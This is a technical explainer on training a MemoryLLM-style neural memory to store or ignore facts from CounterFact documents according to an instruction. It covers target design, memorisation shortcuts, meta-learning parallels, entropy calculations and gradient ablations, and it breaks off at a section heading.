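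A small calculation shows how much the model gains by using the instruction. Two out of three questions about the facts in a document concern the targeted fact. A model that ignored the instruction could do no better on these questions than give the false answer a probability of 2/3 and the true answer 1/3. Its average loss would be

−(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) ≈ 0.64

A model that follows the instruction can bring this loss close to zero.

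The program that sets the target answers should keep track of every fact the model has been told to learn, because one of those facts can later come up in a neighbour question. For example, CounterFact has records for both the Ferrari F40 and the Ferrari Mondial, with "Microsoft" and "Nintendo" as the false makers. An episode might tell the model to learn from one document that Microsoft developed the F40, and from the next that Nintendo developed the Mondial. The two cars have the same true maker, so a neighbour question for the Mondial could ask who developed the F40. The target then has to be "Microsoft". If the program gave every neighbour question its true answer, it would train the model to forget the earlier document.

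The space before an answer can also cause errors, because many models treat a word and the space before it as one token. This means " Honda" and "Honda" can be different tokens. *counterfact tracing* puts a space before every answer because its answers directly continue the sentence. In a chat format the answer starts the model's reply, so it normally needs no space.

### A worked episode

The episode below follows the February version's rules. The facts in the documents are real CounterFact records, but the combinations, rewordings and neighbour questions are made up for illustration.

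- **Document 1:** Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in Sweden. Pantelis Kafes plays in the position of catcher. Windows Embedded CE 6.0 is a product of IBM.
- **Document 2:** Dateline NBC premiered on PBS. Emilio Lussu speaks French. Cao Yunding was native to Dublin.
- **Document 3:** Porsche 911, created by Honda. Henry Mackenzie originates from Honolulu. Percy Snow, the goaltender.
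- **Document 4:** Roberto Clemente plays football. Apple A5 was created by Google. Kuala Langat, located in India.

At each step, the model receives one document with its instruction, then answers that step's questions. The targets for the Porsche 911 are in bold.

| Step | Instruction: learn only | Question | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Countries | Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in | Sweden | Targeted fact |
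| 1 | Countries | The country of the Autonomous University of Madrid is | Sweden | Targeted fact, reworded |
| 1 | Countries | The Alhambra, which is located in | Spain | Neighbour fact |
| 1 | Countries | Pantelis Kafes plays in the position of | midfielder | Ignored fact |
| 1 | Countries | Dateline NBC premiered on | NBC | Upcoming fact from document 2 |
| 1 | Countries | Porsche 911, created by | **Porsche** | Upcoming fact from document 3 |
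| 2 | TV, entertainment and news organisations | Dateline NBC premiered on | PBS | Targeted fact |
| 2 | TV, entertainment and news organisations | The first channel to show Dateline NBC was | PBS | Targeted fact, reworded |
| 2 | TV, entertainment and news organisations | Saturday Night Live premiered on | NBC | Neighbour fact |
| 2 | TV, entertainment and news organisations | Emilio Lussu speaks | Italian | Ignored fact |
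| 2 | TV, entertainment and news organisations | Porsche 911, created by | **Porsche** | Upcoming fact from document 3 |
| 2 | TV, entertainment and news organisations | Roberto Clemente plays | baseball | Upcoming fact from document 4 |
| 3 | Car companies | Porsche 911, created by | **Honda** | Targeted fact |
| 3 | Car companies | The maker of the Porsche 911 is | **Honda** | Targeted fact, reworded |
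| 3 | Car companies | Porsche Cayenne, created by | Porsche | Neighbour fact |
| 3 | Car companies | Henry Mackenzie originates from | Edinburgh | Ignored fact |
| 3 | Car companies | Roberto Clemente plays | baseball | Upcoming fact from document 4 |
| 4 | Sport | Roberto Clemente plays | football | Targeted fact |
| 4 | Sport | The sport that Roberto Clemente plays is | football | Targeted fact, reworded |
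| 4 | Sport | Babe Ruth plays | baseball | Neighbour fact |
| 4 | Sport | Apple A5 was created by | Apple | Ignored fact |

The question "Porsche 911, created by" is worded identically at steps 1, 2 and 3. The target is "Porsche" at steps 1 and 2, because nothing the model has received by then mentions the car. At step 3 the model receives the document and the car-company instruction, and the target becomes "Honda". The model therefore can't get all three right from the question alone. The target for the Porsche Cayenne is still "Porsche" at step 3, so a model that had replaced "Porsche" with "Honda" everywhere would get that question wrong.

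If document 3 had come with an instruction to learn only the facts about US cities and states, the target for the Porsche 911 would have stayed "Porsche", but the target for where the Scottish novelist Henry Mackenzie came from would have been "Honolulu".

Eight of the 21 target answers are false and 13 are true. Without the five early questions, there would be eight of each. Bennett and colleagues report 96 questions for each training batch of 24 documents, but this counts only the four questions about each document. Six episodes like this one would add 30 early questions.

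The early questions don't cover the facts equally. The model gets two about the Porsche and two about Roberto Clemente, but only one about Dateline NBC and none about the university in Madrid, because document 1 targets that fact and no step comes before it. One solution is to ask about the fact the first document targets while the memory is still empty. The later version does this in a separate experiment on users' preferences.

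### Adding refusals and formats

The February version covers refusals and formats in a second experiment. The later version includes them in its main test on CounterFact, which uses three kinds of instruction. A fact instruction still tells the model to learn one category and ignore the rest. A refusal instruction tells it to learn everything in the document except one category, and to answer "Sorry" when asked about facts in that category. A format instruction tells it to learn only the document's layout and to use that layout in all later answers.

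After a fact instruction, the model now gets one question of each kind: one about the targeted fact, one about a neighbour fact and one about an ignored fact. It gets five questions after a refusal instruction. For document 3 with an instruction to refuse questions about car companies, they could be:

| Question | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Porsche 911, created by | Sorry | Refused fact |
| The maker of the Porsche 911 is | Sorry | Refused fact, reworded |
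| Porsche Cayenne, created by | Porsche | Neighbour of the refused fact |
| Henry Mackenzie originates from | Honolulu | Fact to learn |
| Arthur Conan Doyle originates from | Edinburgh | Neighbour of the fact to learn |

The same question about the Porsche 911 can now have any of three target answers: "Honda" when the model is told to learn facts about car companies, "Porsche" when it is told to ignore them, and "Sorry" when it is told to refuse questions about them. Refusals are useful because they are harder to get right by accident. A model that failed to take in the document would still answer "Porsche", just as if it had successfully ignored the false fact, but it would be unlikely to answer "Sorry".

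To train the model on formats, Bennett and colleagues give every training document one of 40 layouts, made from four data formats (JSON, YAML, CSV and TOML) with ten labels each. Each training episode has one format instruction, at a random step from 1 to 4. From that step on, every target has the layout of the document that came with the instruction. In one of the JSON layouts, "Honda" becomes {'reply': 'Honda'} and "Sorry" becomes {'reply': 'Sorry'}. Before the format instruction, the targets are plain words, even if the documents are in JSON. The fact instructions also tell the model to ignore the layout. Bennett and colleagues saved a fifth format, XML, for testing.

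Like a new fact, a new format changes the target only once the instruction arrives. But a format affects every later answer, while a new fact should affect only answers about that fact. The program therefore has to set the correct answer first and then format it. If document 3 came with a format instruction, the model should ignore all the facts in the document, and the target for the Porsche 911 would be "Porsche" in the new format.

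The later version also repeats questions about earlier documents in the episode, to train the model to keep what it has learned. For example, step 4 of the worked episode could repeat a question about the university in Madrid, and the target would still be "Sweden". However, the later version describes these repeated questions only for its experiment on preferences and does not list them in its account of CounterFact training.

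### Early questions without a true answer

The preference experiment uses conversations instead of lists of facts. In each one, a simulated user mentions two to five preferences on different topics, and the instruction is to remember only those about one topic. The questions are multiple choice, with one option that suits the user's preference and three sensible replies that are not tailored to it.

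For example, a user might mention liking family gatherings with homemade Mexican food, and the instruction might be to remember only preferences about food. A later question could be what to cook for a birthday, with tacos as option A and other dishes as options B, C and D. The target is A after the conversation, but there is no correct answer before it, since any of the dishes would be a reasonable suggestion.

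Bennett and colleagues solve this by using the model's own answer as the target. If the model chooses C with an empty memory, C is the target for the early question. This trains the model not to change its answer before it has a reason to. Each early question concerns a preference from the next conversation that the model will be told to learn.

### The true answer or the model's own answer

The same choice arises with facts. The targets for ignored, neighbour and upcoming facts can be either the true answers or the answers the original model gives without any document. These are the same when the model knows the fact. When it doesn't, training on the true answer teaches the model a new fact as well as the skill of following instructions.

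Pantelis Kafes was a Greek footballer, and a small model may well not know his position. Suppose that without a document it gives "striker" a probability of 0.6 and "midfielder" 0.05. In the worked episode, his position is an ignored fact with the true answer, "midfielder", as its target. The loss starts at −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, even though the document hasn't changed the model's probabilities at all. Training will lower this loss by teaching the model that Kafes was a midfielder. With "striker" as the target, the loss starts at −ln(0.6), or about 0.5, so there is much less to correct.

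If the model has no way of knowing the true answer, using that answer as the target may also teach it to make plausible guesses that differ from the answer in the document. Li, Rawat and colleagues kept the original model's wrong answers as targets for a similar reason.

The model's own answer is also a better target when a prompt has several good answers. "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" could reasonably end with "Madrid", but CounterFact lists only "Spain" as correct. Training a model to replace "Madrid" with "Spain" does not help it follow instructions.

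There are still good reasons to use true answers. They are already in the dataset, while using the model's own answers requires running the model on every question before training. The model's answers can also be unusable, for instance if it replies with a whole sentence or changes its answer when the question is reworded. Using them would also train the model to repeat its mistakes, which is undesirable if people are going to rely on its answers.

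A bigger problem arises when the model's own answer is the same as the false answer. Meng and colleagues found with GPT-2 XL that this is not rare in small models. If a model already answers that Kafes was a catcher, using its own answer would make "catcher" the target whether the instruction is to learn the fact or to ignore it. The example would then not train the model to distinguish the two instructions. Using the true answer would make the targets differ again, but it would also teach the model a new true fact.

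A practical approach is to ask the original model every question before training, in more than one wording, and to choose the targets for ignored, neighbour and upcoming facts accordingly:

| Original model's answer | What to do |
|---|---|
| The true answer | Use it as the target |
| Another correct answer, such as "Madrid" | Use the model's answer |
| A wrong answer that differs from the false answer | Use the model's answer, or remove the fact |
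| The false answer | Remove the fact |
| Different answers to different wordings | Remove the fact |

Removing facts is usually the simplest option, and a reasonably capable model should still have plenty left from the more than 17,000 training facts. The remaining facts will mostly be about well-known subjects, though, so it would be sensible to check that the trained model also follows instructions about obscure ones. If the only problem is a neighbour question, the program can replace it with another of the record's ten neighbours.

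When the target is the original model's own answer, it is often better to train on the probabilities it gives to all the possible answers than on its top choice alone. If the original model gives "striker" a probability of 0.4, and "midfielder" and "defender" 0.3 each, training with "striker" as the only correct answer would push its probability towards 1 and make the model much more certain than it was. Training on all three probabilities, with the KL divergence as the loss, teaches the model to keep them as they were.

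These probabilities should come from a copy of the model saved before training. If they came from the model being trained, any damage to its knowledge would become part of the targets. For example, a model that had started to answer "Honda" too early would be trained to keep doing so.

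## How a model comes to give the false answer always, and how to prevent it

If every training question about the Porsche 911 has "Honda" as its target, a model can reduce its loss on these questions to zero by storing "Honda" in its weights as the car's maker. It then gives the false answer with or without the document and the instruction.

The cross-entropy loss can't by itself stop the model from always giving the false answer, because it depends only on the probability of the target and not on how the model arrived at it. Repetition makes the problem worse. The first time the Porsche comes up in training, the weights don't yet link it to Honda, so only reading the document helps. Later, a stored answer works just as well. In the training sets that Bennett and colleagues built, most facts appear in several documents, always with the same false answer.

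### The lowest loss without reading the document

The remedy is to give the same question different targets at different times. How well this works depends on the mix of targets. Let p be the share of questions about a fact that have the false answer as their target. A model that uses neither the document nor the instruction has to give the same probabilities every time. If it gives the false answer a probability of q and the true answer 1 − q, its average loss is

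L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this function is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = p. The best such a model can do is therefore to match the share of false targets, and its loss is then

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is the *entropy* of the targets, which measures how unpredictable they are. Its unit is the *nat* when the logarithms are natural. Entropy is zero if the target is always false or always true, and highest when the two are equally common, at ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. A model that uses the document and instruction can bring its loss close to zero whatever the mix, so using them can lower its loss by at most H(p).

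The table applies the formula to the worked four-document episode. The losses are calculated from its targets, and Bennett and colleagues do not report them. The counts leave out neighbour facts and any repeated questions about earlier documents.

| Questions included | False targets | True targets | Lowest loss without reading (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted facts only | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted and ignored facts | 8 | 4 | 0.637 |
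| Targeted and ignored facts, plus five early questions | 8 | 9 | 0.691 |

The early questions add more than the very small amount these totals show, because the totals treat all facts alike, while a model can store a different answer for each subject. Without the early questions, every fact in the worked episode has only one target, such as "Sweden" for the university in Madrid and "midfielder" for Pantelis Kafes. A model trained repeatedly on this episode could memorise these answers and reach zero loss. The early questions give Dateline NBC, the Porsche 911 and Roberto Clemente two targets each, which raises the lowest possible loss for such a model to 0.44.

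In the full training set, choosing instructions at random partly prevents this, because a fact targeted in one document may be ignored in another. A rough estimate assumes that every document has five facts, that each fact appears once in each of the five training sets, and that the model goes through the data once. About 67% of the facts are then targeted at least once. Of these, 37% never come up in a question about an ignored fact, so without early questions the model would be trained only on their false answers. With early questions, the share falls to about 6%. The remaining facts are targeted only in the first document of an episode, and early questions miss them unless some of the questions are asked while the memory is still empty.

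Bennett and colleagues' total of 96 questions per batch leaves it unclear whether the early questions are added to the four for each document or replace some of them. If one of the two questions about the targeted fact were moved to an earlier step for documents 2 to 4, the episode would have five false targets and seven true ones, and the lowest loss would be 0.679. The two readings give nearly the same lowest loss, but anyone reproducing the method should choose one and record it.

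The share of false targets matters as well as the entropy, because H(p) is the same at 0.3 and 0.7. A model that ignores its input does best by favouring the false answer at 0.7 and the true one at 0.3. With the later version's questions, four documents with fact instructions give four false and four true targets, so the entropy is already at its maximum of 0.693. Adding five early questions would lower it to 0.617, but would also make the true answer the better default. Too many true targets are safer than too many false ones, although they do little to teach a model to learn from documents.

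Giving a question more weight in the loss shifts the balance in the same way as adding more questions of its kind. In the preference experiment, Bennett and colleagues weight the loss on a preference to learn three times as heavily as the loss on an ignored preference or an early question. With one question of each kind, targets that follow the user's preference carry 3/5 of the total weight, compared with 3/4 if the early question is left out.

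### Four ways of answering

Entropy measures how much a model gains by using its input, but not which part of the input it uses. For example, a model could read the document and ignore the instruction. The table compares four simple policies at step 3 of the worked episode. At that step, the document says that Honda created the Porsche 911 and that Henry Mackenzie comes from Honolulu, and the instruction is to learn only about car companies. The last column shows step 1, before the document arrives. Wrong answers are in bold.

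| Policy | Targeted fact: Porsche 911 | Ignored fact: Henry Mackenzie | Neighbour fact: Porsche Cayenne | Upcoming fact: Porsche 911 at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the false answer | Honda | **Honolulu** | Porsche | **Honda** |
| Always give the true answer | **Porsche** | Edinburgh | Porsche | Porsche |
| Copy the document | Honda | **Honolulu** | Porsche | Porsche |
| Obey the instruction | Honda | Edinburgh | Porsche | Porsche |

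The table assumes that no training document mentions the Porsche Cayenne, so the model has no stored false answer about it. In practice the model may extend the answer "Honda" from the 911 to the Cayenne, but this could happen whether it stored that answer in its weights or copied it from the document.

Without the early questions, always giving the false answer and copying the document get the same 12 of the episode's 16 questions right. The document's contents are identical to the stored false answers, so the two policies give different answers only to questions about those facts asked before the document arrives. With the five early questions included, obeying the instruction gets all 21 questions right, copying the document gets 17, always giving the true answer gets 13, and always giving the false answer gets 12.

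Early questions can miss another shortcut. A model could memorise the false answers and use the instruction to decide when to give them, without reading the document. It would answer "Honda" after any instruction to learn about car companies and "Porsche" the rest of the time. This policy also gets all 21 questions in the episode right, because none of the early questions is from a category that the model has already been told to learn.

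Asking about another car at step 3, such as the Ferrari F40, can catch this failure. If no document so far has mentioned that car, the target is "Ferrari", but a model that relies on the instruction and its stored answers will give the false maker, "Microsoft". Randomly built episodes will include such questions only occasionally, but a program could easily add more by drawing some early questions from the category named in the current instruction.

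### The memorisation problem in meta-learning

The same shortcut causes trouble in *meta-learning*, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can pick up a new one from a few examples. In each task, the model receives some examples, which have the role of the document and instruction, and then answers test questions. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, showed that a model can end up ignoring the examples if the test question alone is enough to work out the answer. They define complete memorisation as

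I(answer; examples | question, weights) = 0

Here I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when changing the examples doesn't change the model's answer to a given question. In the Porsche example, the model would then give "Honda" the same probability with any document and instruction as with none.

In one experiment, Yin and colleagues used images of objects rotated on a table. The model had to estimate how far each object was turned from its standard position. For a new object, that position can only be worked out from examples, but a network can memorise it for the 50 training objects. They tested two common methods on 15 new objects. MAML adapts to a task by taking gradient steps on the examples, and conditional neural processes (CNP) compress the examples into a list of numbers, somewhat like a neural memory.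 Both often memorised the training objects and then did badly on new ones. The models that memorised also had a lower training error than those that used the examples, so anyone choosing by training error would have picked the wrong model.

The usual defence is to make the tasks *mutually exclusive*, so that no single set of answers can solve all of them. In image classification, researchers do this by shuffling the labels between tasks. A character might have label 3 in one task and label 11 in the next, so the model has to use the examples to find out which applies. Yin and colleagues tested what happens without shuffling by keeping each character's label fixed on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. With one example of each of 20 characters, MAML identified only 7.8% of new characters correctly, compared with 5% for guessing.

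Like shuffled labels, questions about ignored and upcoming facts pair the same question with conflicting targets. They are a weaker defence because a fact in CounterFact has only two possible answers, whereas with shuffling, a model that ignores the examples has to guess among 20 equally likely labels.

Another defence is to remove from the question anything that identifies the task. In a simpler experiment, Yin and colleagues had models fit wave-shaped curves of different heights, which both methods could do easily from a few points. When the question also stated the curve's height, both methods memorised the 20 heights used in training and did badly on others. This defence can't work for facts about real subjects, because a question about the Porsche 911, for example, has to name it.

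### Changing the false answer between episodes

A closer equivalent of label shuffling would be to give each fact several false answers and use a different one in each episode. The Porsche 911 could come from Honda in one episode, Nissan in another and Microsoft in a third. The model would have to read the document to know which answer to give.

If a fact has k false answers that are equally common, each is the target in a share p/k of the questions. The lowest loss for a model that ignores its input then becomes

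H(p) + p ln k

With p at 2/3 and ten false answers, this is 0.637 + 1.535, or about 2.17 nats, more than three times the figure for a single false answer. Using several false answers also helps against the model that combines stored answers with the instruction. That model can determine when to give a false answer but not which one, so its loss can't fall below p ln k, or 1.54 nats, whereas with a single false answer the loss could reach zero.

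This would be a fairly simple change to the program that writes the documents. For each fact, the program could draw a false answer from other records with the same kind of fact, after checking that the answer isn't also true. It would have to use that answer throughout the episode, and all targets that depend on the document would have to match the answer. The replacements would also need low initial scores, like the original false answers.

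Training would still need to include early questions, asked about the car before its document arrives. A model that can't predict which false answer will come next may learn that the true one is usually not the target. With two-thirds of the targets false, its best default would be to give "Porsche" a probability of one-third and divide the rest among the ten false makers. Early questions increase the loss from that default.

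The argument for changing the false answers is based on this calculation and the results with shuffled labels. Bennett and colleagues use the one false answer that CounterFact supplies.

### Limiting what the weights can store

For problems where labels cannot be shuffled, Yin and colleagues limit how much information about the training tasks the weights can hold. They treat each weight as a random value with a learned average and spread, and add a penalty to the loss:

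loss = prediction error + β × KL(learned distribution of the weights ‖ standard normal distribution)

Storing an answer for every training task requires precise weights that differ from the standard normal distribution, which the KL term penalises. Using the examples incurs a smaller penalty, because the term covers only the weights that do not take part in adapting to them. β sets the strength of the penalty. If it is too small, the model still memorises, and if it is too large, the weights can't hold enough information to do the task at all.

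| Test | MAML | MAML with penalty | CNP | CNP with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated objects (mean squared error, lower is better) | 5.39 | 2.26 | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| New characters, one example each (% correct) | 7.8 | 83.3 | – | – |

Ordinary methods of preventing overfitting helped much less. Weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero, reduced the CNP error only from 8.48 to 6.86. Yin and colleagues also tried limiting the information in the network's internal signals instead of its weights. This worked in some runs but not others, probably because a network can work out the answer first and then pass on only the answer, which contains very little information.

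Pulling a language model's weights towards a standard normal distribution would destroy the knowledge they hold, such as the fact that Porsche makes the 911. It would make more sense to penalise changes from the original model, for example with a KL term on its answers when the memory is empty. Training on early questions, with the original model's probabilities as targets, does almost the same thing one fact at a time.

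It would also be hard to restrict only the weights that answer questions, because Bennett and colleagues' model uses the same weights to write to its memory and to read from it. A limit on storing false answers could therefore also make the model worse at learning from documents. Choosing how strong to make the limit would take some experimenting.

### Answers that appear too often

When training data leans towards certain subjects, a model can also fall back on a few overrepresented answers. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) found this tendency in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, when they taught Llama 3.1 8B new facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. The model could not answer questions about any of these facts beforehand. They used *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices whose product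 is added to each large weight matrix. The trained model also became more confident and rarely declined to answer.

Their facts were true, and the training used no documents or learning instructions, so this failure is less specific than giving one particular false answer to each question. It can still happen with false facts, since CounterFact has only about one distinct answer for every 29 records. If "Antarctica" were the false continent for hundreds of places and the true one for hardly any, a model could lower its loss by answering "Antarctica" to every question about continents. Before training, it is worth counting how often each answer is a false target and how often it is a true one, then replacing some of the most lopsided answers. Drawing false answers from a wider pool would also help.

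Pletenev and colleagues got the best results by mixing the new facts with facts that the model already knew. This improved more of the model's other answers, and harmed fewer, than adding rewordings of the new facts did. Scores on general question-answering tests still fell.

The mixture also slowed learning. A model trained on 3,000 new facts alone had learned 98% of them after ten passes through the data. With ten known facts added for each new one, it had learned only 48%. With ten rewordings of each new fact instead, it had learned 99%. Questions about neighbour and upcoming facts resemble the known facts in this experiment, since their targets are mostly answers the model already gives. Adding many of them may therefore require longer training, and a low score partway through does not necessarily mean the mix is wrong.

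### An experiment without the early questions

There is no direct evidence yet that early questions prevent a model from always giving the false answer. Bennett and colleagues included them for that purpose but report no comparison with a model trained without them. The only part of the training they remove in an experiment is the adjustment of how the model writes to its memory, and the questions stay the same. The later version describes early questions for the preference experiment but does not list them for CounterFact, so it is unclear whether the model that produced its CounterFact scores was trained with them.

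The preference results offer some indirect evidence that the memory model did not learn a blanket habit. In that experiment, the habit would be to pick the reply that looks most tailored to someone, whatever the user has said. When told to ignore a preference, the model picked the matching reply in 24.8% of cases, almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But the test used people who were not in the training data, so it could not detect answers memorised in training.

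There are reasons to expect either outcome. Questions about ignored facts already penalise a model that always gives the false answer, and they may be enough when there are thousands of facts and few repetitions. On the other hand, the rough estimate above suggests that more than a third of the targeted facts would never have a true target without early questions. A fair experiment would train three versions of the model on the same documents and instructions:

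| Version | Questions per episode about facts in the documents | False and true targets |
|---|---|---|
| With early questions | 8 targeted, 4 ignored, 5 upcoming | 8 and 9 |
| With extra ignored facts | 8 targeted, 9 ignored | 8 and 9 |
| With neither | 8 targeted, 4 ignored | 8 and 4 |

Removing the early questions changes both when the model is questioned and how many of the targets are true. The version with extra ignored facts separates these two effects. It has as many true targets as the version with early questions, so if the two perform differently, the timing must matter. If they do equally well and the remaining version does worse, the difference comes from the balance of true and false targets.

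Each version should have several runs with different random seeds, because a single run could easily give a misleading result. In the experiment with rotated objects, Yin and colleagues found that a model could end up either memorising or using the examples, depending on its starting weights and the random order of training.

### Checking for damage with an empty memory

The most direct way to test whether a model always gives the false answer is to ask it about the training facts while the memory is empty. Scores on new facts cannot reveal this problem, because the model has no stored false answers for facts that were never in its training data. It could learn perfectly from new documents and still say that Honda makes the Porsche 911. The validation loss also misses this problem, since it too uses facts that the model never trained on.

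Yin and colleagues used a similar check, measuring how well their models did on the training tasks before seeing any examples. MAML scored highly on this check but badly on new tasks, which showed that it had memorised the answers. With the penalty on the weights, its score on the check stayed close to chance, as it should when the labels are arbitrary. For facts, the baseline should be the original model's score rather than chance, because that model should know most of the true answers and may already give some of the false ones.

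The check takes four steps:

1. Before training, ask the original model about every training fact in at least two wordings. Record the probabilities it gives to the true and false answers.
2. Repeat the questions during and after training, each time with an empty memory and no document or instruction in the prompt.
3. Calculate how much the share of false answers has risen. Do this separately for facts that were targeted at least once, for facts that were only ever ignored, and for test facts that were never in training.
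4. Compare the probabilities as well, since they can reveal damage before any answer changes.

Suppose the original model gives "Porsche" a probability of 0.9 and "Honda" 0.01. After training, these might be 0.6 and 0.3. The model still answers "Porsche", so a count of false answers would show no change, but "Honda" has become 30 times as likely. A few more passes through the data could make "Honda" the top answer.

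Li, Rawat and colleagues ran this kind of check when they tested their models without a passage. They found a small rise in false answers, which gives a rough idea of what careful training can achieve.

The facts the model gets wrong suggest what to change. If false answers have become more common only for the targeted facts, the model has probably memorised them, and the remedies are more early questions, false answers that change between episodes or fewer passes through the data. If the model also does worse on the test facts, memorisation can't be the whole explanation. The model may have started to favour a few common answers or to avoid true ones in general, so it makes more sense to rebalance the answers and add a KL term like the one in InstructReplay.

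## Training the memory update to obey the instruction

Bennett and colleagues started from MemoryLLM, a model with a neural memory that stores whatever text it receives. They changed its input to include an instruction with each document, then trained it to store different things depending on the instruction.

### How MemoryLLM stores a document

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a *hidden state*, a vector (list of numbers) that reflects the token and the text before it. In *MEMORYLLM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave each of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B its own memory of 7,680 such vectors, about a billion numbers in total.

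To store a document, the model does the following at every layer:

1. It processes the document together with the last 256 vectors in that layer's memory, which come from the previous update.
2. It takes the last 256 of the resulting hidden states as new memory vectors.
3. It deletes 256 old vectors at random and adds the new ones at the end, so the memory stays the same size.

By the time a question arrives, the document is no longer in the context window. At each layer, every token of the question attends to all the vectors in that layer's memory, as if they were earlier text. The weights stay the same throughout, and storing a document requires no gradient step.

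Wang and colleagues tried several simpler designs. A memory in only one layer was almost useless. With memory in only the upper half of the layers, the model answered 22% of SQuAD questions correctly just after storing the relevant passage, compared with 39% with memory in every layer. With 128 vectors stored per document instead of 256, it answered 25% correctly. They tried blending old and new vectors instead of deleting some of the old ones, but this often damaged both. The model sometimes couldn't fully recover even the latest passage.

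MemoryLLM's original training splits a text in two, stores the first part and has the model predict the second, which does not train it to leave anything out. This training also does little to protect neighbour facts. After storing one false fact from CounterFact, the model favoured the false answer 98.5% of the time, but it favoured the true answer on only 57% of neighbour facts, down from 82% before.

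### Adding the instruction

Bennett and colleagues used a version of MemoryLLM built on Llama 3, with 7,098 vectors per layer. They put the learning instruction before the document, with markers around each, and the model processed both in one pass.

The order of the instruction and the document matters because a hidden state cannot reflect later tokens. If the car-company instruction comes first, the hidden states for "Honda" and "Honolulu" can already reflect that the instruction covers Honda but not Honolulu. If the instruction came last, the document's hidden states in that pass would be the same under every instruction.

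As before, the update rule takes the old memory, the instruction and the document. With ψ for its trainable numbers, it is

M_t = U_ψ(M_{t−1}, I_t, D_t)

In MemoryLLM, the rule is the storing procedure above, so ψ is the model's own weights. Only the latest 256 vectors of the old memory in each layer affect what the model writes to memory, and the rest either stay unchanged or disappear.

Training minimises the total loss over an episode:

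L = Σ_t Σ_(q, y) ℓ(y, p_θ(· | q, M_t))

The outer sum runs over the documents in the episode, and the inner sum runs over the questions q that follow each document, with their target answers y. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, and p_θ(· | q, M_t) is the model's probability distribution over answers to q, given weights θ and memory M_t.

In step 3 of the worked episode, with the car-company instruction, the model might give "Honda" a probability of 0.8 for the Porsche 911, "Porsche" 0.9 for the Cayenne and "Edinburgh" 0.5 for Henry Mackenzie after storing the document. The three answers add 0.22, 0.11 and 0.69 to the loss, so most of the loss comes from the Mackenzie fact, which the model should have ignored. With the instruction about US cities and states, the same document would push the weights in a different direction.

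The loss depends only on the answers, so the model can learn to store facts in the memory vectors in any way that produces the right answers.

### The training recipe

In the February version, Bennett and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Episode | 4 documents, each with an instruction |
| Batch | 6 episodes, or 24 documents and 96 questions |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵, constant |
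| Optimiser | 8-bit AdamW, weight decay 0.01 |
| Gradient clipping | Maximum norm of 25 |
| Hardware | 6 A100 GPUs |
| Stopping | When validation loss stops falling after a full pass |

The optimiser uses gradients to update the weights. The 8-bit version of AdamW saves GPU memory by storing its running statistics on past gradients less precisely. Clipping shrinks unusually large gradients so that one odd batch can't move the weights too far.

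For each document in an episode, the model stores the document with its instruction, then answers the questions two at a time. After each pair, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. It adds up these gradients over six episodes before changing the weights.

The gradient passes first through the answer, including the attention to the memory, and then through the pass that wrote the latest vectors. If the model wrongly says that Mackenzie came from Honolulu, training can therefore change both how it uses its memory and what it stores about Mackenzie.

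The gradient goes back only one document. Bennett and colleagues also include questions about earlier documents in the loss, but if a question at step 3 concerns document 1, the gradient goes back through the writing of document 3 and no further. This can train the model to write document 3 without interfering with older facts and to read what is left of document 1, but it can't directly train the model to write document 1 more durably. Following the gradient back through all four documents would do that, but would require much more GPU memory. Because of a similar constraint, when Wang and colleagues first trained MemoryLLM and passed gradients through the writing stage, they let the model read only the newly written vectors instead of the full memory.

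Each pass through the data uses 400 documents from each of the five training sets. These 2,000 documents make 500 episodes and lead to about 83 changes to the weights. All the models reached their lowest validation loss in fewer than ten passes, so they learned the skill in at most about 800 weight changes. This was possible partly because MemoryLLM could already store and use text.

Bennett and colleagues trained each model once, with the same settings for their memory model and the models they compared it with. This is fair to the other models, but it does not show how much results vary between runs or whether another learning rate would work better. Someone repeating the work should try a few learning rates and random seeds, and choose between them using both the validation loss and the check with an empty memory.

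Training changes the model's weights, and after that new documents change only the memory. This memory is never empty, because MemoryLLM comes with vectors left over from its original training. To undo everything the model has learned in use, an engineer should restore a saved copy of this starting memory rather than fill it with zeros, because the model has never run with a blank memory.

### Blocking the gradient to the writing stage

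A model could follow instructions by storing only the targeted fact, or by storing the whole document and using the right parts when answering. To find out which matters more, Bennett and colleagues trained a second version in which the gradient went through the answer but not through the writing stage. This version could learn to read its memory more selectively, but it got no direct training in what to write.

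The comparison uses the experiment that mixes fact, refusal and format instructions. *Accuracy* is the share of targeted facts for which the model favours the false answer. *Selectivity* is the share of ignored facts for which it favours the true answer, and *specificity* is the same measure for neighbour facts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low value reduces it sharply. The figures are for questions about the most recent document.

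| Model | Accuracy | Selectivity | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM before this training | 81.8 | 19.2 | 75.2 | 38.7 |
| Gradient through the answer only | 75.4 | 24.8 | 72.2 | 44.5 |
| Gradient through both stages | 95.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 84.1 |

Full training raised the overall score by 45.4 points, while training only the answer raised it by 5.8. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain thus depended on the gradient reaching the writing stage. Most of the difference was in selectivity, the score that depends most on obeying the instruction. The model with only the answer trained never answered in a new format, while the fully trained model did so 67% of the time.

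Training the answer alone helped somewhat. The original MemoryLLM hardly ever refused questions when instructed to, but the restricted model refused 55% of the questions it should have, and 48% of its refusals were correct. Some information about the instruction must have reached the memory even without training for it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the restricted model because the same weights write to the memory and read from it. When training changed the weights to improve the answers, it also changed how the restricted model wrote, and no training signal corrected any harm to the writing. This may be why its accuracy fell below that of the original MemoryLLM. A fairer test would use separate weights for writing and reading, and train only the reading weights. The restricted model might then do somewhat better, but it would need a large improvement to close the 40-point gap.

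### What the model writes

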